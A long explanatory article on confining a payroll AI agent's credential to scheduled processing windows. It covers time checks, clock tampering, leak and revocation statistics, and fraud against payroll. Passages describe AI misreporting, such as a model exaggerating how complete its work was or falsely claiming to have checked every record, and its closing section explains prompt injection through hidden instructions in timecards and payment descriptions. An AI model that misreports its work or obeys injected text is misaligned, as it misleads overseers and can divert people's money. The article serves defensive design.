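Some systems have no time conditions but let an administrator disable an account, as Workday does for its agents. If the system has an API for this, a scheduler can enable the account at 9 a.m. and disable it at 3 p.m. KodeKloud suggests scheduled programs for recurring hours on AWS, because AWS policies accept only complete dates.

A copied password or key doesn't work while the account is disabled. But a resource that checks only a token's signature and dates will still accept a previously issued access token until it expires.

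This method can fail in two ways, and the more dangerous failure is harder to notice. Payroll can't start if the 9 a.m. job doesn't run, so somebody will investigate. If the 3 p.m. job doesn't run, employees still get paid and nothing appears wrong, but the credential may keep working for the next 330 hours. A TRBAC role has the same weakness if nobody writes the rule that disables it.

In a safer design, the scheduler writes the next window's dates into the resource's policy. If the job fails, the policy still contains the previous window's dates, which have passed, so access stays closed. The company learns of the failure when the agent can't start.

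Anyone who controls the scheduler can change the window. The scheduler also needs a credential that can open payroll access at any hour, so the company should restrict that credential to this one account or policy and keep it away from the agent. Schedulers can usually handle recurring jobs, but cron, the standard Unix scheduler, has no simple notation for alternate weeks. The company could run the job every Thursday and have it stop unless the week number, counted from 4 January, is even.

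### Keys that change every period

In the last three methods, a stolen long-lived secret becomes useful again when the next window opens. Using a different key for each window prevents this. The simplest version creates a new key pair before each run, registers the public key with the payroll database and destroys the private key afterward. Unlike ordinary key rotation, it leaves no working key between runs.

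Keys, like tokens, can carry dates. Connect2id's *JSON Web Key (JWK) expiration, not-before and issued-at times* gives an example of a key that expires one hour after its start time. The dates don't stop the key from working outside that hour, so the database has to check them.

Cryptographers have also designed key-insulated schemes, in which the public key stays the same while the private key changes. For the payroll agent, such a scheme would work roughly as follows:

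1. The company creates one public key, a first private key for the agent and a master secret. It registers the public key with the database and puts the master secret on a separate device, called a helper, which stays offline between runs.
2. Before each run, the helper uses the master secret to produce an update and sends it to the agent's machine.
3. The machine combines the update with its current private key to make the key for the new run, then erases the old one.
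4. The agent signs its requests with the new key, and each signature includes the number of the run.
5. The database checks the signature against the unchanging public key. It accepts run 3, for example, only during the third window.

A thief who copies the key for run 3 cannot calculate the key for run 4 without the helper's next update. The basic schemes guarantee this as long as the thief has stolen keys from no more than a fixed number of runs. A thief who obtained both the agent's key and the master secret could produce every later key.

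If the helper fails, the agent has no key for the next run, so it cannot get access and payroll may be late. The run numbers can follow any calendar, but changing that calendar requires control of both the helper and the database's list of windows. The main obstacle is that the database and the bank would have to support the scheme. An ordinary new key pair for each run gives the company most of the same protection.

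Time-bound key schemes address a related problem, encrypting data for subscribers. The provider encrypts each period's data with a different key and gives each subscriber a secret that can be used to calculate only the keys for the periods they paid for. These schemes are a poor substitute for a processing window because decryption doesn't involve a clock. Someone who has the key for the 14 January run and a copy of that day's encrypted records can read them at any time.

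### Choosing among the five

| Place of the check | What a thief with a copy can do outside the window | Who can change the schedule | If a component fails | Recurring window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the credential | Nothing, if the resource checks both dates | The issuer, for new credentials only | The end date still holds if the issuer is down, but a missing nbf check allows early use | No, one start and one end |
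| Resource's policy | Nothing at that resource | Anyone who can edit the policy | An Allow that lacks information grants nothing | Weekly on Google Cloud; on AWS, one start and end per statement |
| Issuer | Use an access token until it expires | The issuer's administrators | The agent gets no new tokens, unless the issuer ignores a missing calendar | Yes |
| Scheduler | Use any access token still valid | Anyone who controls the scheduler or the account | The account stays on or off, as it was | Yes |
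| Changing keys | Nothing, and nothing in later windows | Operators of the helper and the resource | The agent gets no key for the next run | Yes |

The resource's policy is usually the best place for the main check, because every request has to reach the resource, including one made with a forgotten key. The company's scheduler could write each window's dates into the payroll table's policy, which could also require a token issued since the window opened. A thief with an old token or a permanent key would then fail the check even during the window.

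### Checking at the start, at each request or at the end

A payroll run lasts for hours, so the company also has to decide how often to check the time. Tallam distinguishes three policies.

Checking the time only at the start of the workflow is simple, but it lets the agent keep working after its permission has ended. If the window closes at 3 p.m., for example, an agent that opens a bank connection at 2:50 p.m. could keep using it after that.

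If the time is checked at each access, the agent loses access when the window closes. However, this can interrupt the work partway through, for example when the agent has updated 1,200 of the 2,000 employees' records. Someone may then have to undo or complete the changes.

A check at completion happens before the system releases the results. It could stop a late draft payroll from reaching the manager, but the computing used to produce the draft would be wasted. It can't undo a payment the agent has already sent, or keep salaries secret once the database has disclosed them to a thief.

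Tallam calls this choice a governance decision as well as a technical one, but considers a check at each access the sound default. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the system should authorise each use of a tool when the agent attempts it, taking into account the time as well as who is asking, what for and on whose behalf. Their argument rests on complete mediation, a long-standing security principle that every access attempt needs its own check. The principle is especially relevant to agents because nobody can reliably list their requests in advance.

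Tallam also cites an analysis by Parakhin, which found that the number of unauthorised actions after a company withdraws permission can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that sends ten requests a second could make 9,000 before a 15-minute token expires. This is a problem for revocation because no one can predict when a theft will be discovered. The window's closing time is set in advance, so the issuer can write it into the token. The database can then check that time against its own clock at every request, without contacting the issuer.

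For payroll, checking the time at each request adds almost no overhead. A check at the start is still useful for refusing a run that has too little time left to finish. It is a separate question whether permission must still hold when a queued payment takes effect.

### Whose clock decides

The software that checks the time uses its own clock. If the resource enforces the window, changing the clock on the agent's machine may make the job start at the wrong time, but it won't make the credential work outside the window.

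Cloud providers check the time of a request by their own clocks, but they differ on which moment counts. Alibaba Cloud uses the time when it receives the request, while Tigris, a data storage company, uses the time when its server processes it, according to *Enforcing Date Time restrictions*. If a window closes at 3 p.m., a request that arrives two seconds earlier and waits three seconds in a queue would be on time for Alibaba Cloud but late for Tigris.

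When the issuer writes the dates and the resource checks them, they use separate clocks, which rarely agree exactly. According to Authlib, the usual allowance for this difference when checking expiry times is no more than a few minutes. Allowing five minutes at each end would lengthen the payroll window from six hours to six hours and ten minutes. The company can offset the later closing by setting the expiry time to 2:55 p.m.

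Clock differences can also block legitimate work. If the issuer's clock is 20 seconds ahead of the payroll database's, a token created at the start of the run will appear to the database to have been issued in the future. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a report filed against the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, points out that the standard allows some leeway for expiry but doesn't specify whether to accept a token whose issue time is slightly in the future. A strict database might refuse the agent's first requests, so the agent should wait briefly and try again.

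An attacker who can change the resource's clock can defeat the time check. For example, on 20 January, when the window is closed, an attacker could open the next window eight days early by moving the payroll database's clock forward to 9 a.m. on 28 January. Moving the clock back to the morning of 14 January would make expired tokens from that day's run valid again and put false times in the database's logs.

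If an attacker moves the issuer's clock from 20 to 28 January, the issuer will create a token dated 28 January. A database with the correct time will refuse that token if it checks nbf. If it checks only exp, it will accept the token immediately and for the next eight days, even though the issuer meant it to last 15 minutes. Moving the issuer's clock back doesn't help the attacker against a database with the correct time, because the new tokens have already expired.

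An attacker is more likely to target the clocks on the company's own servers than those of a large cloud provider. Many computers set their time from a server on the network, and an attacker who can forge that server's replies may be able to shift their clocks. The Kerberos specification therefore requires protection for any time service that its hosts use over a network. The company can use authenticated time servers, compare several of them and raise an alarm if a clock suddenly jumps. It should also deny the payroll agent's account permission to set the clock on any machine that checks the window.

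## How much a window reduces the harm from a leaked credential

A correct time check still leaves the question of how much safer it makes the company. The argument for a window has three premises:

- The credential leaks, or the thief tries it, while the window is closed.
- Every resource refuses it at that time.
- The company revokes it before the window next opens.

If all three premises are true, the thief gets nothing. The calculations below assume that the refusals happen, because whether they do depends on where the company puts the check. The other two premises depend on how thieves and companies behave, and the evidence for them is too weak to support the argument.

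### A leak at a random moment

Suppose somebody leaves a copy of the payroll agent's credential in a repository at a time unrelated to the payroll schedule. Let *T* be the length of the pay cycle (336 hours), *w* the length of the window (six hours) and *D* the revocation delay, the time between the leak and when the credential is permanently cancelled.

A thief who tries the credential once, immediately, succeeds only if the window happens to be open. The chance is *w*/*T*, or 1.8%.

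A persistent thief keeps trying until the company revokes the credential. This thief gets in if the leak happens during a window or in the *D* hours before one opens. Those moments add up to *w* + *D* hours in each cycle, so the chance of at least one usable moment is

min(1, (*w* + *D*)/*T*).

The chance reaches 100% when *D* is 330 hours, because no gap between windows is longer than that.

The thief can use the credential for *Dw*/*T* hours on average, because each moment between the leak and the revocation has a *w*/*T* chance of falling inside a window.

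| Revocation delay | Chance of at least one usable moment | Average usable time | Usable time with standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8.9% | 0.43 hours | 24 hours |
| 240 hours | 73% | 4.3 hours | 240 hours |
| 336 hours | 100% | 6 hours | 336 hours |

The window cuts the average time a thief can use a leaked credential by a factor of 56, however long the delay. It reduces the chance of a break-in much less once the delay exceeds a few days. With a 24-hour delay, 91% of thieves get no usable time, but the rest get an average of 4.8 hours each, which is most of a payroll run.

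Using a single value of *D* can also be misleading. Suppose the company revokes 90% of leaked credentials within 24 hours and overlooks the other 10% for 94 days. The average delay is then 247 hours. If every revocation took that long, the chance of a break-in would be 75%. The actual chance is 18%, because most leaked credentials are revoked quickly and the chance of a break-in for the rest can't exceed 100%, however long they are overlooked. Reliable revocation within a day or so therefore reduces the risk more than cutting a delay from six months to three.

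### Leaks during the payroll run

A credential can also leak because the agent is using it. The agent may print it in a log, or an attacker may hide instructions in a document the agent reads and trick it into sending the credential elsewhere. The payroll agent works only while its window is open, so an in-use leak happens when an attacker can use the credential immediately. An at-rest leak, from a repository, configuration file or backup, can happen at any time, as the formula assumes.

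If a share *q* of leaks happen in use and the thief acts at once, the chance of at least one usable moment becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × min(1, (*w* + *D*)/*T*).

With a 24-hour delay, the 8.9% rises to about 54% if half of all leaks occur during use. It is 18% if a tenth do and 91% if nine-tenths do. Shortening the window barely helps, since cutting it from six hours to three would lower the 54% by less than half a percentage point.

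The closest measurement of *q* concerns agent skills, downloadable packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They ran the 3,156 that looked suspicious in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, both normally and with malicious text planted in the material the skill read. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which 466 leaked credentials while running and the other 54 only had a credential in their files. Of the 1,371 problems caused by carelessness, 73.5% involved logs, debugging output or similar displays, and 18.2% were credentials written into code or other files. In 237 skills, the credential leaked only when malicious text was planted.

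By that count, about nine in ten leaky skills leak in use, but this doesn't justify using 0.9 in the payroll formula, because Chen and colleagues counted ways a credential could escape from published packages, not thefts. A leak in use can also behave like an at-rest one. If the payroll agent prints its key to a log on Thursday morning and a thief reads the log on Saturday, the window has already closed. The danger is more immediate when the printed text goes back into the language model's context, as it does in many agent frameworks, because anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the key while it still works.

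Other evidence for both kinds of leak comes mostly from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) counts 28.6 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, and finds at least one credential in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories. The public credentials are at-rest leaks, and the internal ones would be if a thief got into the repository. Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack on software developers, seems to have caused the other kind. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines compromised in the attack and found that 59% were build runners, which hold credentials so they can carry out automated jobs.

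About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian tracks began entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste credentials while fixing something urgent. At the example company, most urgent payroll problems would come up during the run. Although a chat message looks like stored data, a key pasted into one at 11 a.m. on payroll Thursday would work for another four hours.

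These counts only approximate the number of leaked credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes this point about GitGuardian's figure for 2025, which depends on what the detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates. Finding a credential also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

### How soon thieves try a key

Several researchers have planted AWS keys in public places and timed the first attempt to use them. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test by Clutch Security, a company that sells protection for such credentials. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a similar test by Idan Ben Ari of the security firm Cybenari.

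| Where the key was | Clutch Security | Ben Ari |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Docker Hub | Within minutes | About 7 days |
| PyPI | Several hours | About 2 minutes |
| Pastebin | Several hours | About 1 hour |
| npm | Never | Under a minute |
| GitLab | 1 to 5 days | Never |

The two tests agree about GitHub and roughly about Pastebin, but contradict each other almost everywhere else. Each test put only a few keys in each place, too few to show much about the typical delay, and the delay may depend on which scanners were running that week. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024), written by an intern at a security training institute with no product to sell, reports a similar spread from just two keys. Strangers tried the one on GitHub within minutes and the one in a shop's website after three days.

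The fastest times come from CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), a blog post about decoy keys on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, a key was first used 30 to 105 seconds after an intruder read it. A seventh took 37 minutes. These times are measured from when the intruder has the key, rather than from when the key becomes public, as in the other tests.

A thief who tries the payroll key two minutes after an at-rest leak will find the window closed 98% of the time, so whether the thief tries again later matters more than how quickly they first try it.

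Some outsiders who find a leaked key keep trying it for hours. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test by a start-up that was preparing to sell monitoring for private repositories that become public. The start-up put 75 keys in private repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, starting six minutes after exposure. One operation accounted for 126 of those uses. It only checked whether the keys still worked, and it kept checking for a day, even after the repositories were private again. CyberDesserts saw a group of machines return to a key at least 17 hours after the decoy server had shut down.

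In the formula, a thief giving up after a day has the same effect as a 24-hour revocation delay, so a thief who keeps trying for a day would reach the payroll window 8.9% of the time. But the keys in both tests were accepted when the thieves checked them, and a thief might give up sooner on a key that fails the first time.

In an older test at the software company Atlassian, described in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak planted AWS keys under a policy that refused every action. Most of the people who tried the keys attempted one or two actions, usually looking for readable storage, and gave up at once when they found none. A few had scripts that attempted every action AWS offers. The keys stayed active for only a week, so the test can't show whether anyone would have returned two weeks later.

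All of these tests also used AWS keys, which thieves can use to get computing power without knowing who owns them. Someone who steals a payroll credential on purpose probably knows what it gives access to, and the company's employees know when payday is.

### How long a leaked key keeps working

If a credential leaks just after the window closes, the third premise holds only if the company notices the leak and revokes the credential within 330 hours. Many owners of exposed keys take much longer to do this.

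The best independent evidence comes from Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud platforms and payment companies. Old copies of the pages showed that a key stayed public for 12 months on average. They then emailed the owners and tested the keys every day. After 14 days (one pay cycle), the number of working keys had fallen from 1,175 to 865, a drop of about 26%. Owners of AWS keys revoked the largest share, 55%. Almost six months after the emails, 660 keys still worked.

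Owners deleted exposed keys from websites faster than they revoked them. About half of the exposures had disappeared from the websites by day 14, but deleting a key from a page doesn't disable copies that people already have.

If the payroll credential had been one of those keys, it would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of still working when the next window opened, even after a warning. Over 12 months of exposure, a thief would have had 26 windows totaling 156 hours in which to use it.

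Security companies report similar neglect. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that 64% still were. For leaks from 2025, the share was 77%. For *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on 10 August. All had worked when its scanners first found them during the previous four years, and 88% still did. Among working keys whose creation date AWS disclosed, the median age was about five years, though this is the time since the key was created, not since it leaked.

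The telecoms company Verizon reported a shorter time. According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), owners took a median of 94 days to deal with credentials found in GitHub repositories. A chart reproduced by GitGuardian shows that this median is based on 141 cases. In 94 days, the payroll window would open six or seven times, giving a thief about 40 hours in total to use the credential.

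These samples probably make owners look slower than they are. If an owner revokes a key within the hour, it may stop working before any scanner tests it, so it is never counted. Many of the keys that still work also give access to nothing of value. Truffle Security could see the July bill for some of the accounts, and the median was three cents. An owner would have more reason to revoke a payroll credential than one from an abandoned experiment, but would first have to know it had leaked.

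KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public repository for almost six months. The repository came down soon after CISA heard about it, but Apostol reports in *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says* that the AWS keys in it worked for another 48 hours. Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* that another key in the repository, which could change the agency's code, still worked two days after the press reported the leak. According to ASIS International, CISA concluded that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environment.

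*D* starts with the leak, so it is almost six months here, and the payroll credential's window would have opened about a dozen times in that period. An incident team might instead record the delay as two days and calculate that a thief with the credential had only a 16% chance of meeting an open window.

Cloud providers can shorten the delay for some keys. In the test by Codatus, GitHub recognised the exposed keys and alerted AWS, which restricted them between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure. This quarantine does not revoke a key, and it still permits many damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Truffle Security found 929 users whose keys AWS had quarantined but whose owners had left them working. At least 112 had been in that state for about three years. The service also covers only the places GitHub can scan, so it would not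 help with a key in the payroll agent's log.

### What a thief can do in one window

Harm from a leaked credential doesn't build up steadily by the hour, so average usable time is not a good measure of it. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack of 28 November 2025 that the two observed while working for Sysdig, a cloud security vendor. The intruder found a working key in public cloud storage, had administrator rights eight minutes later, and eventually used 19 different identities in the victim's account. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the attack code, because of its speed, its style and its references to things that don't exist.

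Eight minutes is about 2% of the payroll window, so nearly every thief who finds the window open would have that long. With a 24-hour delay, the chance of getting at least eight minutes is 8.8%, compared with 8.9% for getting any time at all. The payroll agent's narrower permissions should prevent a takeover of the whole account, but they allow it to send a payment file, which also takes minutes. For fast attacks, the chance of finding the window open is therefore a better guide to the risk than the factor of 56. Damage can also continue after the window closes, for instance if the thief has used the leaked credential to create another one.

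Short-lived tokens reduce the harm from in-use leaks, which the window limits least. Suppose the agent works with 15-minute access tokens and an in-use leak exposes only the current one. A thief then has 7.5 minutes on average to use it, compared with three hours for a credential that lasts until the window closes. The window is still needed to limit the harm from an at-rest leak of the long-lived secret used to obtain the tokens. The table gives the average usable time if half of all leaks are in-use leaks and the company revokes the leaked credential after 24 hours.

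| | Credential used directly | 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Six-hour window | 1.7 hours | 17 minutes |

The combination looks impressive, but a thief still has a 54% chance of getting in at all, because a token stolen during the run works for at least a moment. The figures in the right-hand column also depend on the long-lived secret staying out of the logs. Chen and colleagues found a skill that printed its refresh token next to its access token, which would let a thief get new access tokens until the window closed.

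### Limiting actions instead of hours

At ten actions a second, a thief's software could read the records of all 2,000 employees in under four minutes and carry out 216,000 actions in a six-hour window. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that unauthorised actions grow with an agent's speed multiplied by its token's lifetime. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, which sells identity software, argues that credentials for fast agents should expire after a number of actions instead of a length of time.

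Such an operation budget works as follows:

1. The issuer gives the agent a credential that is good for *n* actions.
2. Each action reduces the count by one.
3. When the count reaches zero, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new credential.
4. If the company has revoked the agent's access in the meantime, the issuer refuses.

After revocation, a thief can carry out at most the *n* actions left on the credential, however fast the thief's software runs, whereas a time limit doesn't cap the number of actions.

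Parakhin simulated how many actions an agent can take after its credential is revoked, using time steps called ticks. In the main scenario, one agent updating sales records performs 100 actions per tick, and the company revokes its credential at the start. With a token that lasts 60 ticks, the agent carries out 6,000 unauthorised actions. It carries out 500 with a revocation message that takes five ticks to arrive, and 50 with a budget of 50 actions. Ten repetitions gave identical results.

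The simulated results had to match the formula because nothing in that scenario is random. The simulation multiplies 100 by 60 and gets 6,000. This confirms that the program follows the formula, which is sound, but it isn't evidence about real systems. In another scenario, more relevant to payroll, a company revokes the access of a compromised payment agent that has passed its permissions down a chain of other agents, and the agents act slowly and at random. Time-limited tokens allowed 29.9 unauthorised actions on average and a budget of 60 allowed 32.3, so the budget gave no advantage. A budget helps when the agent is fast or its tokens last a long time.

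With a renewable budget, someone also has to notice the theft, because the issuer keeps renewing the thief's credential along with the agent's until the company revokes access. The payroll company could deal with this by capping the total number of actions in each window. Assuming a normal run at this invented company takes about 5,000 actions, a cap of 6,000 leaves some slack and is one thirty-sixth of the 216,000 that the time limit alone permits. A thief's actions would count toward the same cap, so the agent might reach it before finishing, which would prompt payroll staff to investigate.

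Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits the number of unauthorised actions but not how serious they are. A thief with 50 actions can choose the 50 most harmful. In payroll, the worst is sending a false payment file, which can direct 2,000 people's wages to the wrong accounts. The company should therefore count payment files separately and allow one per window. Even then, a thief could use the allowance to send a false file before the real one goes out, unless the bank requires a second person's approval.

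Budgets also reduce speed somewhat. With a budget of 50 actions, a run of 5,000 actions needs 100 renewals, compared with about 24 for 15-minute tokens. Parakhin's simulations covered at most ten agents and one central issuer. Every resource that accepts the credential would also have to share the same count of actions, which is harder than checking an expiry time against a clock.

### Attempts outside the window as an alarm

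A payroll agent has no reason to use its credential between runs, so an attempt to use it then means that either someone has stolen it or something has gone wrong in the company's own software. If the credential worked at all times, the same request could be an ordinary late job, and the payroll database would accept it.

Security teams already plant credentials to detect theft. The Atlassian keys, for which AWS refused every action, were honey tokens, bait used only to reveal who takes it. When someone tried one, AWS logged the refusal. A program then looked up where the team had planted that key and sent an email or paged the person on duty. In the test by Bourke and Grzelak, strangers tried 82% of the keys left on a code-hosting site, all about 30 minutes after the leak. On a text-sharing site, they tried only 9%, after 12 to 48 hours.

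A windowed credential acts as its own honey token for 330 of every 336 hours, and this alarm may reduce harm more than the refusals themselves. Suppose a key leaks between runs and a thief tries it six minutes later. The log entry takes another 15 minutes to arrive, the upper end of the usual range for AWS according to CyberDesserts. If a program revokes the key as soon as it reads the entry, *D* is 21 minutes, and even a persistent thief has a 1.9% chance of getting in, almost as low as for a thief who tries once. Without the alarm, the leak might go unnoticed for the 94 days that Verizon measured, and a persistent thief would be certain to get in.

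Automatic revocation is usually risky because a false alarm can stop a working system. The risk is lower between payroll runs. If the alarm was caused by an engineer's test, or by a request that the agent retried two seconds after the window closed, the company has up to two weeks to issue a new credential. A false alarm at 8:55 a.m. on payroll day leaves much less time, so in the last hour or two before the window opens, the company may prefer to have a person decide whether to revoke the credential.

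The alarm should go off only when someone proves they have the credential, such as by sending a request with a valid signature. Otherwise, anyone who knows the account's name could get the company to revoke its key before every run. The resource therefore has to check the credential and log the result even when the window is closed. AWS doesn't log reads and writes of the payroll table by default, so the company would also have to turn that logging on.

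It also helps to send alerts to a program instead of an inbox. Pack received so many alerts about the key on GitHub that he turned them off. Nearly all the attempts to use it came from a single company. With a real credential, that company's intent wouldn't matter, because its attempts would prove that the key had leaked.

A thief who knows the schedule, perhaps because it was in the same configuration file as the key, can avoid the alarm by waiting until 9 a.m. on payroll Thursday, when their activity will look much like the agent's. The alarm also doesn't catch a thief who gets the key while it is in use and exploits it before 3 p.m. It works best against automated scanners that try everything they find, which account for most of the attempts in the planted-key tests.

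### Keys that look dead to a scanner

Dormancy can also mislead defenders. Tools such as TruffleHog search code for strings that look like credentials and test each one by sending the provider a harmless request. Security teams use the results to decide what to fix first. A key tested outside its window fails, so it looks like an old key that somebody has already revoked.

Demir and colleagues found 1,515 possible AWS keys and counted only the 283 that worked when they tested them. That was reasonable for their purpose. But the payroll window is closed 98% of the time, so a team that followed the same rule and tested the payroll key at a random time would probably record it as revoked and move on, even though it would work again at the next opening. The window would then have lengthened *D*, the quantity its protection depends on.

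Whether a leaked key looks dead between runs depends on where the company enforces the window. TruffleHog tests an AWS key by asking AWS whose key it is, and AWS answers regardless of the key's permissions. The key therefore still looks live between runs if the time condition is in a policy, but looks dead if a scheduler switches it off at 3 p.m. A thief's scanner gets the same result, so careless thieves as well as careless defenders may ignore a key that looks dead.

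A scanner's failure to confirm that a leaked credential works is a poor reason to ignore it, even if the credential isn't limited to processing windows. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the critical credentials it finds are of types that no scanner can test, such as private keys and custom tokens.

The company can avoid the problem by keeping a list of its windowed credentials, stored as fingerprints so that a thief can't use the list. If a scanner finds one of these credentials somewhere it shouldn't be, the company revokes the credential without testing it. A scanner that does test it will be trying to use it outside the window, which should set off the alarm.

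## What can still go wrong while the window is open

Dormancy and the out-of-hours alarm protect the payroll agent's credential only while the window is closed. At 11 a.m. on payroll Thursday, the database and the bank accept the credential, as they should.

Six hours of access can still allow a lot of harm, because the company lets the agent send the payment file during that window. If each employee takes home £1,200 per run, one file moves £2.4 million in a few minutes.

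The time check shows only that a credential is valid now, not that a particular request is proper. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific action.

### A bank account changed before the run

Suppose a thief has tricked one employee into typing a password into a fake login page. At 8 p.m. on Tuesday 12 January 2027, the thief signs in to the company's self-service payroll site as that employee and replaces the bank account number. The agent's credential is dormant and plays no part in this. The run then goes as follows:

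1. At 9 a.m. on Thursday the window opens, and the agent reads everyone's hours, salary and bank account, including the new one.
2. The employee's pay comes to £1,200, the same as last time, so a comparison of amounts with earlier periods shows nothing unusual.
3. The manager sees a normal total of £2.4 million and approves it.
4. At 2:10 p.m. the agent sends the payment file, and the bank accepts it.
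5. On payday the thief receives the employee's wages.

The agent made no mistake and stayed within its hours and permissions. A one-hour window would have had the same result.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack malicious data injection and gives attacker-supplied financial values as an example. It distinguishes this from attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. A false account number contains no instruction, so an agent trained to ignore hidden instructions would still send money to that account.

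Thieves already divert wages this way without help from an agent. In *Investigating targeted "payroll pirate" attacks affecting US universities* (2025), Microsoft describes a group it calls Storm-2657. From March 2025, the group used 11 hijacked accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Some victims had no second login step, and others typed their one-time codes into a fake page that sent the codes to the thieves. The group then opened victims' Workday profiles and changed where their salaries went. It also created email rules that deleted Workday's warnings about the change. Microsoft says the attacks did not exploit a flaw in Workday.

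Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a similar campaign against employees in Canada. The thieves emailed the personnel department from a victim's own account and asked it to change the victim's bank details. In one case the department replied with instructions, the thieves followed them in Workday, and the employee lost a paycheck.

It is hard to say how common this is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, but that category covers far more than wages. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses since January 2025 across bank, payroll and health savings accounts combined.

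One remedy is to freeze bank details before each run. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, says thieves often change the details just before payday so that there is less time for anyone to notice. If the company froze details from 9 a.m. on Monday, Tuesday's change would miss the run and the wages would go to the old account. But a thief who knew about the freeze could make the change on the previous Friday. A thief who didn't know would still have a good chance of avoiding it, because the freeze and the window together cover only 78 hours of every two weeks, or 23%. Any change that missed one run would also take effect in the next.

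A freeze therefore gives time for a check, but does little without one. Emailing the employee is a poor check because Storm-2657 deleted such emails. The accounting firm Kaizen CPAs recommends calling the employee on a phone number already in the company's records. That should work if the number was recorded before the thief gained access. The timing matters because Storm-2657 added its own phone numbers to victims' accounts as a second login step. The firm also recommends accepting changes only through the self-service site. This blocks requests made by email, but the thieves in both of Microsoft's reports made changes through self-service.

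The company could keep paying the old account until someone has confirmed the new one by phone. If 20 employees change banks in a pay cycle, someone has to make 20 calls. An employee who has already closed the old account may get paid late.

### Mistakes by the agent

An agent can also cause harm with no attacker involved. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model fell short of skilled researchers in the company's own work because it often stated guesses it could easily have checked as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims or ignored key instructions. Anthropic saw fewer reckless actions than with earlier models, which it attributes partly to tighter controls on destructive tools. These observations come from research and engineering, and Anthropic gives no error rate, so they don't show how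 often a payroll agent would go wrong.

A payroll agent might treat a missing timesheet as a normal week and pay someone who is on unpaid leave. It might also report that it had compared all 2,000 employees with the previous period when it had compared only 1,400. The window prevents neither mistake, because both happen during ordinary work.

The best remedy is to have an ordinary program recalculate everyone's pay from the approved hours and rates, and compare the results with the agent's draft line by line. The program should also produce the list of completed checks that the manager sees, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of what was checked. The program can't catch an error in the approved hours.

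### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. A language model receives as text both its operator's instructions and the documents it processes, and it may follow a sentence in a document as if the operator had written it. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text telling an agent to forward a month of internal messages. Anthropic considers any agent exposed that can both read private data and act for a user. The payroll agent does both, and 2,000 employees can write text that it may read, such as comments on timecards.

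The attacker doesn't need the credential or any access during the window. A comment typed on 5 January takes effect when the agent reads it on the 14th, and the out-of-hours alarm never goes off.

An attacker can plant the text for very little money. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on the assistant of a bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be made to deliver a convincing phishing message.

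*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at such attacks against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and the use of a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

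Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, which an outsider usually wouldn't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for a single exchange, not a real-world frequency. The models are also about a year old. The requirement to hide the attack still matters for payroll, because a manager who reads only the agent's summary would miss the attacks that succeeded.

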